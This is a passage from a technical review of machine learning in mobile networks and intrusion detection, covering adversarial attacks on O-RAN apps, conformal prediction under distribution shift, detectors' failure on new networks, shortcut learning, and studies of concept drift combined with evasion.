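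Defences helped less than in 2024. Against the interference classifier, distillation only slightly increased the average change the attacker needed. Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, raised it by about three times as much, but the attack still succeeded once the average change reached 0.35. This test favoured the defence, because the altered training examples came from the same kind of copy the attacker used. Gajjar and colleagues suggest monitoring the shared data and app behaviour and regularly checking permissions, but they did not test these measures.

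The attack is more realistic if a malicious app can easily get write access. Gajjar and colleagues argue that a signed app can hide code that activates later, and that most controllers do not monitor apps after installation. They also cite security failures at Virgin Media O2, NTT Com and SK Telecom as evidence that operators make mistakes with access. Those incidents exposed customers' data, and none involved a learned model.

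### An attacker who controls only a phone

Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has write access. Their attacker is an ordinary subscriber who can change how their own devices behave but cannot see the model or its output, and so has to guess which changes will do harm. The researchers built six learned systems from published designs and public data.

| Task of the model | What the attacker changes | Effect |
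|---|---|---|
| Separate active from background traffic, to set priorities | Extra packets and junk data from six devices | Strong for three devices, slight for the others |
| Estimate channel quality from other measurements | Signal strength, or packets and bytes sent | Large for signal strength, none for packets or bytes alone |
| Forecast channel quality from past reports | One false report a minute | Errors build up over ten minutes |
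| Recognise the modulation of a signal | Random noise in the signal | Large at high noise, with a neural network hit harder than decision trees |
| Divide transmission power among 20 phones | The reported position of one phone | Others in the same cell lose 3–20% of their data rate per unit of spectrum |
| Assign services to parts of the network, from the operator's own KPIs | The hour and day of use | None |

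In the third case, only about 1% of the reports were false. But the model makes a forecast every second from the last 30 reports, so one false report a minute affects half of its forecasts. A false report of zero did far more harm than one close to the true value.

In the fifth case, the model allocated power correctly for the position it received, but the position was false. Adversarial training can't fix this because the model made no mistake. The operator would have to check the position some other way, which Apruzzese and colleagues say is expensive and could cancel the advantage of using a learned model.

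The sixth system was immune because an outsider can't influence the inputs that determine its decisions. Removing the inputs that an attacker can change can also repair a vulnerable system. In the second case, doing so stopped the attack and reduced accuracy by only about 1%. But this protects only against outsiders, since a malicious app with write access could still change the operator's own KPIs.

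An attacker with only a phone would also find it hard to reproduce the power-saving attack, because phones can add traffic to a cell but can't make a busy cell look empty. The added traffic could keep cells switched on and waste power, which does less harm than switching off cells that people need.

These tests used datasets, some made before 5G, rather than operators' equipment. The operators that Apruzzese and colleagues interviewed agreed that such attacks were feasible.

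### Conformal prediction: a margin from past errors

None of these defences measures how far an operator can trust a single prediction. Conformal prediction, which Gohil and colleagues used in data centres, adds a range to each prediction without changing the model.

Suppose an rApp forecasts a cell's load an hour ahead, and the operator wants a range that contains the true load 90% of the time. The operator sets aside 99 past forecasts not used in training, called the calibration data, and sorts their errors by size. The 90th smallest error is the margin. If it is 5 percentage points, a forecast of 40% becomes a range from 35% to 45%.

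This works because the next forecast's error joins the other 99 to make 100. If all 100 come from the same mix of conditions, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, where the margin covers it. In general, with n calibration errors and a tolerated miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

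where the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight calibration errors and a 10% target, the formula asks for the ninth smallest of eight, so no finite margin is enough.

The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a poor model gets a wide margin. But it is an average over all conditions. Suppose that 90 of the 99 calibration forecasts were for quiet hours, with errors of up to 5 points, and nine were for busy hours, with errors of 11 to 19 points. The margin is the 90th smallest error, which is the largest quiet-hour error, about 5 points. The range is right in almost every quiet hour and wrong in every busy hour, but it still meets the 90% target.

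In a power-saving app, the busy hours matter most. Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025), in *Conformal Calibration*, recommend that the controller act on the worst value in the predicted range, for example by switching a cell off only if the top of the range is low enough. This is safe only when the range contains the actual value.

### When conditions differ from the calibration data

The argument about ranks fails if the new forecast comes from a different mix of conditions. Suppose a festival raises the share of busy hours from 9% to 40%. The 5-point margin now covers only about 60% of forecasts. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give a limit to this loss:

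coverage ≥ 1 − α − d

Here d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each input. In the example, d is 0.31 and the guarantee falls from 90% to 59%, so the actual loss is close to the worst possible.

Weighted conformal prediction repairs this when the shift is a known covariate shift. Each calibration error gets the weight

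w(x) = (frequency of x now) / (frequency of x in the calibration data)

Quiet hours have fallen from 91% to 60% of the total, so each quiet-hour error counts 0.66 times. Busy hours have risen from 9% to 40%, so each busy-hour error counts 4.4 times. The method also adds the new input's weight, treating its error as infinite, and then sets the margin to the error at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. The margin is 17 points for a quiet hour and 18 for a busy one. If new busy-hour errors are spread evenly between 10 and 20 points, the ranges contain the true value about 92% of the time.

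The repaired ranges are much less useful. In a quiet hour, a forecast of 40% now has a range from 23% to 57%, although quiet-hour errors never exceed 5 percentage points. The repair also works only if the calibration data include busy hours, and it can't correct for a concept shift, such as one caused by a faulty link.

A controller often can't calculate the new frequencies, because it has no data from the new conditions. But it usually has some information about the context, such as whether users are walking or driving. Yoo and colleagues use records from past contexts to train a neural network that estimates the weights from this information alone. The network receives equal numbers of inputs from two contexts and learns to identify which context each came from. If it gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the first context, it estimates that the input is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as frequent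 there as in the second. After training on many pairs, it can estimate the ratio for a context from which it has no data.

One test used an app that classifies 5G traffic into four types. The calibration data came from driving users in mixed surroundings, and the test data came from stationary users in residential areas. For a classifier, conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers instead of a numerical range. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target. The context-dependent version met it, with an average of 1.26 traffic types per list at a 10% target miss rate. Subtracting an estimate of d from the tolerated miss rate instead needed an average of 1.54.

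In a simulation with bursts of interference, the prediction sets from ordinary conformal prediction left out the correct message 15.1% of the time, compared with a target of 10%. The context-dependent version performed almost as well as a method that used the exact weights. This is encouraging because it did so even though the assumption of a pure covariate shift did not hold, as the best decoding depends on the interference.

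The guarantee now depends on the network that estimates the weights, and it weakens as that network's average error grows. The network may also be given an unfamiliar context, and a controller without data from the new conditions can't measure the error. The traffic test covered only nine combinations of location and movement, all from one dataset, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of context.

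### Why an attacker voids the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that nobody chooses the inputs in order to cause errors. In the example, an attacker who kept the cell busy all day could reduce the coverage of the 5-point margin to almost zero. Weights could correct for this if the operator knew how often the attacker would attack, but the attacker can change how often at any time.

A malicious app that overwrites the load readings causes a concept shift, which weighting can't repair. A reading of 20% no longer means what it did in the calibration data, because the true load may be 80%. Yoo and colleagues leave guarantees under adversarial conditions to future work. *What If We Had Used a Different App?* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses weighted conformal prediction to estimate the KPIs that another app would have achieved in the same situation. This could help an operator review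 a suspicious decision, but the basic method assumes that the reported KPIs contain no random or adversarial noise.

Simeone and colleagues describe an online version with a guarantee that holds even if an adversary chooses the data. It adjusts the margin after every forecast. Written for a margin q, the rule is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(mₜ − α)

where mₜ is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if not, and η sets the size of the steps. With η = 2 points and α = 10%, the margin grows by 1.8 points after a miss and shrinks by 0.2 after a hit. It stays level only if one forecast in ten is a miss. Adding up the changes over T forecasts gives

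share of misses = α + (qₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ − qₛₜₐᵣₜ) / (ηT)

where the two values of q are the margins at the end and the start. Load lies between 0% and 100%, so the margin stops growing once it passes 100 points. Starting from 5 points, the share of misses over 1,000 forecasts can be at most about 15%, and over 10,000 at most about 10.5%, whatever the attacker does.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average, so an attacker can concentrate the misses at the worst time. If errors jump to 17 points, a margin that starts at 5 points will be too small for seven forecasts in a row. With a forecast every 15 minutes, it takes an hour and three quarters to catch up.

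The rule also needs the true values, but a malicious app that can overwrite the load readings might also overwrite the later readings used to check the forecasts. The margin would then be calibrated to the false data. 3GPP's monitoring has a similar weakness because it relies on what phones report.

### Can ADORN tell drift from tampering?

Wider margins make a model's errors less harmful but don't correct them. Retraining can correct them, but operators have to decide when it is worth the resources it uses. *ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to make this decision for a traffic forecaster in O-RAN.

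ADORN sorts traffic into eight states by its mean and variance, and each state has its own forecasting network. In each state, an agent chooses whether to retrain that network. The reward depends on whether the forecast error is above 25%. At an error of 35%, the reward is +80 for retraining and −100 for doing nothing. At an error of 20%, it is −60 for retraining and +25 for doing nothing.

Subudhi and colleagues trained the agent on eight traffic scenarios from an emulated network. The table shows the results after training, with eight decisions in each round.

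| Policy | Retrainings per round | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrain | 8 | 15–16% |
| Retrain at random | about 4 | 18–19% |
| ADORN | 1–3 | 17–18% |

ADORN avoids most of the retraining with little loss of accuracy. But even random retraining kept the error well below 25%, so the test was not demanding. Subudhi and colleagues also did not compare ADORN with the obvious alternative of retraining whenever the error exceeds 25%. ADORN calculates the error before it chooses an action, so this rule would always earn the higher immediate reward. The agent receives only the mean and variance, so it has to learn to approximate the rule.

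ADORN cannot distinguish drift from tampering, which Subudhi and colleagues do not discuss. If a malicious app alters the traffic readings and the error rises, the reward favours retraining, as it would after a real change in demand. The forecaster then learns from the altered data, making this a poisoning attack. An attacker could also alter the readings without changing their mean or variance much. The agent would then stay in the same state and make the same choice as before, however large the error became.

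Unfamiliar traffic is a problem even without an attacker, because the agent stores its experience in a table with one row per state, which Subudhi and colleagues acknowledge generalises poorly to states it has not seen. To tell drift from tampering, an operator would need a second measurement that the attacker can't change, such as a count made in the base station. If both measurements show the same change, the traffic has probably changed, but if only the shared database shows it, retraining would be a mistake.

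## Intrusion detectors moved to another network

Operators cannot check an intrusion detector the way they can check a traffic forecast against the traffic that arrives, because nobody reports the attacks the detector misses. They therefore depend on tests run before deployment, which have poorly predicted how detectors perform on other networks.

### From labelled flows to alarms

Most learned detectors group packets into flows and compute a few dozen numbers for each flow, such as its duration, its packet count, the average packet size and the gaps between packets. Researchers also label each flow in the training data as benign or attack, which they can usually do because they launched the attacks themselves on a test network. A model, often a set of decision trees, learns from the labelled flows to give each new flow a score between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm if the score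 exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. A traffic classifier works in much the same way, but identifies the application or website behind a flow.

Researchers grade detectors with a handful of measures:

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attack flows that trigger an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of benign flows that trigger one.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks.
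- F1 combines two of these: 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).
- AUC, another name for AUROC, is here the chance that a random attack flow scores higher than a random benign one, whatever the threshold.

F1 depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of benign flows. If half of 10,000 flows are attacks, it raises 4,750 true alarms and 50 false ones, and its F1 is 0.97. If only 1% are attacks, it raises 95 true alarms and 99 false ones, and its F1 is 0.65. Some papers instead report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign flows in proportion to the number of flows of each kind. When attacks are rare, a detector that never raises an alarm has a weighted F1 close to 1.

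In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so much research on using machine learning to detect unusual traffic had led to so few systems in operational use. They argued that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to what it has seen before, but these detectors were meant to find new attacks. They also noted that every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, that normal traffic varies enormously, and that good test data are scarce.

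### Trained on one network, tested on another

Three recent studies trained models on traffic from one network and tested them on traffic from another without retraining. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) used two public datasets that the same Canadian institute recorded in 2017 and 2018. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) trained four models small enough for factory equipment on one industrial dataset and tested them on two others, Gotham and WUSTL. *One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to recognise 25 online services on a Czech research network and tested them on traffic from the operator Orange in another country.

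The table's last column gives the score of a rule that learns nothing, calculated from the share of attacks or the number of services in the test data.

| Test | Measure | Same dataset | Other network | Rule that learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouke and colleagues, 2017 to 2018 | Weighted F1 | 0.965 | 0.606 | 0.60 (never raise an alarm) |
| Hakim and colleagues, to Gotham | F1 for attacks | 0.97 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.19 (flag every flow) |
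| Hakim and colleagues, to WUSTL | F1 for attacks | 0.97 | 0.09–0.13 | 0.14 (flag every flow) |
| Akbari and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.71–0.93 | 0.35 at best | 0.04 (guess at random) |

The detector of Bouke and colleagues raised few alerts on the 2018 data. It caught 6.4% of attacks and barely ranked attacks above benign flows, with an AUC of 0.53. Its 12 features mostly measure how varied a flow's packets are, on the theory that attack tools send more uniform traffic than people do. For example, one feature estimates the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of packet sizes as ½ ln(2πeσ²), where σ is their standard deviation. But the average of these features was higher for attacks than for benign flows in 2017 and lower in 2018, so the same value could indicate an attack in one dataset and benign traffic in the other. This is a concept shift. The study tested this transfer only with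 the entropy features, so it doesn't show how the usual flow features would have done.

In the opposite direction, from 2018 to 2017, the model's F1 was 0.757, higher than the 0.720 it had on its own dataset. But it caught only 49% of attacks and flagged 19% of benign flows. The F1 rose because the 2017 data contain a larger share of benign flows.

The industrial detectors failed by raising too many alarms. The decision tree caught 98% of the attacks in the WUSTL data, but its precision of 7% implies that it also flagged about 99% of benign flows. This failure is partly due to the WUSTL recordings having no TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection, which Hakim and colleagues filled in with zeros.

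They also tested on samples that they call balanced, but the reported precision, detection rate and accuracy imply about 37% attacks in the WUSTL sample and 10% in the Gotham one, almost the same as Gotham's natural share. F1 was 0.39 to 0.53 for WUSTL and 0.17 to 0.28 for Gotham, and they concluded that balancing can reverse which network looks harder. This comparison mostly reflects the different attack shares, though the WUSTL result still shows how strongly F1 depends on the share of attacks.

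Akbari and colleagues provide the cleanest test of a change of network, because both operators' recordings date from October 2021 and the passage of time can't explain the loss of accuracy. Both datasets have the same labels and the same inputs: the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets that carry data. A set of decision trees was the most accurate method on the Czech test data, at 93%, but reached only 23% on the other operator's data. A rule that copies the label of the most similar training flow fell from 87% to 24%. The best result there, 35%, came from a large transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. All these results are well above what guessing would achieve, so some of what the classifiers learned carries over, but far too little for an operator to rely on.

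### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

A detector can miss every new attack even when its scores separate those attacks from benign traffic. Suppose benign flows score between 0.01 and 0.10, the attacks in the training data score around 0.9, and a new kind of attack scores 0.2. Every new attack ranks above every benign flow, so the AUC is a perfect 1, but none reaches the threshold of 0.5, so the detection rate is zero.

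Something similar happened when Bouke and colleagues trained a detector on the Monday to Thursday traffic of the 2017 dataset and replayed all 703,000 flows from Friday. Using the usual flow features, alone or with the entropy features, the detector had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 but a detection rate of only 0.08. The false-alarm rate was close to zero, so there was plenty of room to lower the threshold.

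The difficulty is finding the right threshold. The one that best separated attacks from benign flows in the training data was even higher, at about 0.7, so it didn't help. Labelled flows from Friday would have solved the problem, but an operator seldom has them in time. Flagging the top 1% of recent scores needs no labels, but it would miss almost all the attacks during a flood, and in one stretch of the replay 46% to 99% of flows were attacks. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists. At an AUC of 0.84, the benign flow scores higher than the attack in 16% of attack–benign pairs, and when benign flows vastly outnumber attacks, even a small share of them scoring high can produce more false alarms than real ones.

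The Friday test is only partly a test of change over time, because the earlier days contained few or no attacks like Friday's, which were floods from many machines, port scans (probes for open services) and a bot. In a sample of Friday's traffic, the detector caught 18% of the flood flows, 0.1% of the port scans and none of the 329 bot flows. An attacker who knew which attacks were missing from the training data could use one of those. The replay results list the near-total failure under the flood and the partial recovery under the port scans, the reverse of these figures, so the two labels may have been swapped.

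A separate test measured whether the detector could catch two attack families left out of its training data. No version caught any of the 159 attack flows, yet the weighted F1 reached 0.998. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.9987, slightly more than the best model. The failure to catch any flows is weak evidence about new attacks in general, because 157 of the 159 came from one family, the bot, and only two from the other.

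### Shortcuts, and the splits that hide them

These models had done well on their own test data partly because of shortcut learning, or relying on a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task. Test networks contain many such patterns. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined a dataset of 3.6 million flows from 126 recording sessions on a network of connected devices. In six of its seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single address. Researchers had also recorded each category in its own time window, so the date alone narrows down the category.

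The industrial detectors relied on ports, the numbers that identify which program a packet is for. Earlier work had shown that models can use exact port numbers as a shortcut, so Hakim and colleagues replaced them with four broad categories, but the models then relied on the categories. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

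Whether a test reveals a shortcut depends on how researchers split the data. If flows from one machine appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the machine. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied this overlap for classifiers of encrypted traffic in *Shortcut in Generalization*. Raising the share of source addresses common to both sets from 0% to 100% increased accuracy by 32 to 33 percentage points. When they hid addresses and ports from the models, the same change still added about 8 points, so other fields probably also identify the machine.

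They then kept all flows opened by one machine on the same side of the split. The F1 of the pretrained model YaTC, averaged equally over the classes, fell from 78.3% to 23.2% on a dataset of applications used with and without a virtual private network (VPN), and from 99.1% to 75.2% on a malware dataset. The first drop may be so large partly because the dataset contains few machines. A model that has seen an application on only one or two machines has little chance to learn what the application's traffic has in common across machines.

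Hiding the suspicious fields may not stop a model from using shortcuts. When Yu and colleagues set the addresses to zero only in the test data of the malware dataset, YaTC's score fell from 99.4% to 88.4%. When they also did so in the training data, the score returned to 99.5%. They conclude that the drop mostly reflects the mismatch between training and test inputs. The recovery doesn't show that YaTC had stopped using shortcuts, because it had reached only 75% on a split that puts different machines in the training and test data.

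Splitting data by recording session can also overstate a detector's performance. Roy and Minu kept each session entirely in training or entirely in testing, and decision trees given the time of each flow still reached an F1 of 99.3%, compared with 92.6% without it (both are unweighted averages of the F1 for attacks and for benign flows). Test sessions of each attack fell in the same period as training sessions of that attack, so the time of a flow could still help identify attacks. In use, every flow would come after the training data, and a tree would treat it as if it came from the last recording period.

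Roy and Minu's results are less clear about how much a random split inflates scores. The random split raised the detection rate by up to 14 points but also produced more false alarms, so the average F1 stayed the same or fell. Results varied by 6 to 8 points between three repetitions, more than most of the differences between feature sets. They also attribute the detection of 28% of DNS beaconing (malware contacting its controller through ordinary name lookups) to the attacker's address, because the rate fell to zero with behavioural features alone. But that comparison also removed ports and protocol details, so the address may not be the cause.

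BiasSeeker, a tool by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looks for shortcuts before any model exists. For each packet field X it measures the link with the label Y as

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

Here I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, E[I] is the value expected by chance, and H is entropy. A score of 1 means that the field determines the label. People then sort the highest-scoring fields into three kinds:

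- Identifiers that leak the label, such as addresses, ports and server names.
- Fields whose absolute values mark a particular session, such as sequence numbers and timestamps. Using differences between packets instead removes much of this.
- Fields that depend on the surroundings rather than the application, such as the TCP window size, the amount of data a receiver is ready to accept. Its distribution changed far more than that of packet length between a fast network and a slow, lossy one.

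Across 19 datasets, addresses and ports consistently ranked near the top. The method scores one field at a time, so it can miss shortcuts that combine two fields. For example, if attacks used even ports on Monday and odd ports on Tuesday, it would take both the port and the day to identify them.

The tool's accuracy tests were also run only within each dataset, so they don't measure transfer. On the VPN dataset, setting addresses and ports to zero lowered the accuracy of the pretrained model NetMamba by about 5 points. In the test by Yu and colleagues, separating the machines in that dataset lowered the same model's F1 by 49 points. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that hiding the obvious fields doesn't solve most of the problem.

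### How much new training methods recover

The Tsinghua University group behind BiasSeeker also developed a training method for shifted conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *UniAlign*, train a classifier on traffic from several sources at once and push its internal representations of them together:

loss = classification loss + α × (difference in means + difference in covariances)

The two differences compare the representations of each pair of sources, and α is 0.5. The idea is that features common to all the training sources are more likely to hold for a new one. The method then averages the model's weights over a stretch of training when validation error is low and steady, because a model from a narrow dip tends to do worse on new data.

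They tested three shifts, each time holding out one source. The table gives the accuracy of one of their two classifiers.

| Shift | Standard training | UniAlign |
|---|---|---|
| New encryption method | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| New Android version | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| New day of attacks | 92.8% | 94.5% |

The gain averages about two percentage points across both classifiers and all three shifts. UniAlign's developers report it as 2.5%, relative to the original accuracy. Five of the seven rival methods did better with this classifier on the new day of attacks. The developers also made that test easier. It uses the 2017 dataset in which Bouke and colleagues had found a detection rate of 0.08 on Friday, but the developers mixed 0.5% of the next day's attack traffic into each day because the task was otherwise too hard. When they held out Thursday, the training data therefore already included a few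 of Thursday's attacks.

*Traffic-MoE* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a large pretrained model that saves computation by activating only a few specialised parts for each input. Its main results are 70% more throughput and 41% less delay. The paper also claims robust performance under distribution shifts, with few labelled examples, and against traffic shaping, in which an attacker changes a flow's packet sizes or timing to disguise it. Resistance to shaping does not show that the model works on another network, since the disguised flows can still come from the network that supplied the training data.

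Labelled data from the new network can help more, but not reliably. Hakim and colleagues gave their industrial detectors up to 14,805 labelled flows from Gotham. With the full sample, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but smaller samples made no difference. A small recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 flows but only 0.43 with the full sample. A convolutional network never improved. An operator would have to label thousands of flows, including attacks, before learning whether a particular model benefits.

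### Cloudflare's bot detector on 18 November 2025

Cloudflare relays requests for a large share of the world's websites and uses a learned model to give each request a bot score. A low score means the request probably comes from a program, and website owners can set rules that block such requests. On 18 November 2025, a fault in this system caused an outage of several hours. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, explained the outage the same day in a post-mortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

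The model depends on a feature file, which lists its inputs. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the detector can keep up with new bots. That day, a change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size. The software that runs the model normally uses about 60 features and accepts at most 200, and the faulty file exceeded that limit.

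The result depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software a customer was on. The newer version could not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept passing requests on but gave them all a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked low scores therefore turned away many real people, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

The outage was an input failure rather than extrapolation, because the model never received a valid list of features. Neither more varied training data nor an OOD detector that checks the traffic itself would have helped. Checking the file's size before loading it, and keeping the previous file if the check failed, would have prevented the outage. Prince wrote that Cloudflare would treat its own configuration files with the same suspicion as files from users and add more ways to switch features off across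 the network. The older software's default was harmful because it made a missing score look like a very low one, so customers' rules treated every visitor as a bot.

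## Intrusion detection when drift and attack occur together

The detectors in the previous section failed on new traffic even though nobody was trying to evade them. An attacker who also disguises malicious traffic could make them fail more often. If the disguise works better after drift, meaning any shift in traffic over time, than it does on familiar traffic, an operator who tests for drift and attack separately will underestimate the risk.

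### How to recognise compounding

Drift and attack compound if the loss they cause together is larger than the sum of the losses each causes alone:

excess = joint loss − (loss from drift + loss from disguise)

Calculating the excess requires four detection rates, one for each combination of drift or no drift with disguise or no disguise. The rates in this table are invented, and the last three rows are alternative outcomes for the same detector.

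| Conditions | Plain attack traffic | Disguised attack traffic | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 85% | – |
| Drift, losses add up | 70% | 60% | 0 points |
| Drift, losses compound | 70% | 40% | +20 points |
| Drift, losses overlap | 70% | 68% | −8 points |

Drift alone costs 25 points and the disguise alone costs 10, so a joint loss above 35 points means compounding.

Many studies instead report an attack success rate, the share of correct decisions that the attack reverses. This rate can disagree with the excess in points. On familiar traffic, the disguise reverses 10 of 95 correct decisions, or 10.5%. If the losses from drift and the disguise simply add up, the disguise reverses 10 of 70 under drift, or 14.3%. A success rate that rises from 10.5% to 13% under drift therefore looks like compounding, even though the combined loss is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate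 losses.

When drift has already ruined a detector, disguising attacks may do little further harm. One detector in the previous section caught only 8% of a Friday's attacks, so disguising them could have lowered its detection rate by at most 8 percentage points.

### Blind disguises on four years of traffic

*When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, is the first study of drift and attack together in intrusion detection. They used a public collection of benign and malicious raw packets, recorded over several years in a real organisation with more than 300 hosts. They altered the malicious packets directly, so a real attacker could make the same changes. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023, revised in 2026) report in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that the changes were 1 to 100 random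 bytes of padding, and that the attacker controls machines inside the organisation.

This attacker can't see the detector and doesn't know that drift has weakened it. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested 48 detectors in two case studies, covering 8 days and 4 years. The disguises lowered the detection rate under drift, but in some cases they made the malicious traffic easier to catch, probably because padding makes flows larger, which some detectors treat as more suspicious and others as less. An attacker who gets no feedback can't tell which kind of detector they face. elShehaby and Matrawy add that such blind changes sometimes make no statistically significant difference.

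The study compares disguised with undisguised traffic, both under drift, so it can't show whether the losses from drift and disguise compound. Suppose disguise lowers a detector's performance by 10 points under drift. If it would have lowered performance by 3 points on familiar traffic, the losses compound, and if by 20, they overlap. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi themselves call the problem open and ask for further research.

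### A fuller test on Android malware

All four measurements exist for Android malware. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* trained seven types of model on apps from one year and tested them on apps from that year and later years, with and without an attack. The attack changed four or five of the 166 entries that record an app's declared permissions and similar properties. The researchers computed the changes on a simple stand-in model and used them against the seven models.

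The researchers' amplification factor is the attack success rate in the test year divided by the rate in the training year. The table shows the results for the declared properties. "Emulator" and "real phone" refer to where they ran the apps to collect data.

| Data | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Attack success rate | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | One year, never updated | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 1.02 |
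| Emulator | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 1.81 |
| Real phone | One year, never updated | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 1.00 |
| Real phone | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.31 |

Without updates, the amplification factor was about 1, so the attack typically reversed about the same share of correct decisions on later apps as on apps from the training year. Drift had already reduced the number of correct decisions, so that share amounted to fewer points, and the losses overlapped slightly by the definition above.

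Retraining on all earlier apps raised accuracy under attack by 2 to 7 points, but it also raised the attack success rate. The second result contradicts the study's claim that retraining reduces attack success compared with never updating.

The study's main evidence for a link between drift and vulnerability is a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.76 between the gap in years and the loss in accuracy under attack. Accuracy without an attack also fell, so one would expect this correlation even if drift and attack did not interact.

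Small differences between the rows are weak evidence. For any single model, an attack can't lower accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of correct decisions it reverses, yet in the first row it lowers accuracy by 31 points and reverses 22%. This may be because the researchers took the median for each column separately. They also altered only the models' inputs, and point out that an app with those properties might not install or run.

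### When attackers cause the drift

The drift in these two studies happened by itself, but in intrusion detection attackers cause some of the drift, called adversarial drift, by changing their methods when a detector blocks them. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, and notes that it affects both attacks and benign traffic. Aliaga and Menendez (2026), in *Resilience Against Adversarial Concept Drift in Port Scanning*, give the example of slow port scans that attackers shape to look statistically like ordinary traffic.

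The usual response to drift is to retrain the detector on recent traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether retraining also protects against evasion. They built two neural network detectors and a linear classifier from a public 2018 dataset and retrained them daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The attacker fully knew the model as it was on day n and could change its inputs directly.

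On day n, the attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of all three detectors. After the detectors were retrained one day later, their accuracy and F1 were above 90% against attacks based on the day-n model, and this result held the following day. The retraining data contained no disguised traffic, so the detectors had not learned to recognise the attack. Retraining had moved their decision boundaries, and the attacker's changes no longer moved flows across them.

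This protection lasts only while the attacker's knowledge is out of date. It might also come from replacing the model, regardless of the new model's training data. Retraining a detector on the same data from a different random start could help test this, but elShehaby and Matrawy did not include that control. They also altered every flow in the test set, although real attackers control only their own flows.

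In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) studied attackers who learn again each time the detector is retrained. The detector is a set of decision trees that classifies single packets from the 2017 dataset described in the previous section. In each round, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning searches for changes that let malicious packets evade the detector. A defender, also a learning agent, then chooses how to update the detector. The options are to train it on new data as they arrive, ask analysts for a limited number of labels, mix old data with new, or use the detector's own labels.

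The attackers earn extra reward for behaving differently from one another, so that a defence against one is less likely to work against the next. The table shows the detector's accuracy against four attackers in turn, each able to change every input by up to 0.25.

| Attacker | Before the attack | Right after the attack | On old and altered packets together | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
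| 1 | 99% | 89% | 84% | 98% |
| 2 | 96% | 35% | 60% | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | 7% | 56% | 88% |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 45% | 92% |

Retraining restored most of the accuracy each time, and the next attacker removed it again. Rivas and Piplai report an average accuracy of 35% after an attack, compared with about 68% in their earlier work. The 35% probably reflects mainly the altered malicious packets, because a detector that still recognised benign traffic could hardly score as low as 4% on a balanced mixture. On old and altered packets together, the average was 61%. If the earlier 68% was also measured on old and altered packets together, the new attackers were only slightly more damaging.

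It is also unclear whether the variety of attackers caused the fall in accuracy. In another experiment, each attacker had three rounds in a row, with the detector retrained between rounds. The first attacker reduced accuracy to 89% in its first round, 32% in its second and 5% in its third, the same decline as in the table but without any change of attacker. The attacker may have improved with practice, or retraining on its earlier packets may have made the detector easier to fool. A run without the reward for variety would help to settle this, but Rivas and Piplai do not report one.

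The defender's own reward may have held it back. It earns 10 points whenever accuracy exceeds a target. Otherwise it earns

50 × (gain in accuracy) − 10 × (share of training data used)

Suppose the target accuracy is 95% and an attack has reduced accuracy to 35%. A recovery to 94% earns at least 19.5 points, about twice the reward for reaching the target.

The attackers made limited changes to the numbers that the detector reads, and the paper does not describe a check that the altered packets would still work as attacks. Real attackers have less freedom. In the recent literature, elShehaby and Matrawy found only three kinds of evasion attack that an outsider might carry out, and each has a serious obstacle. One assumes that the attacker has half of the detector's training data.

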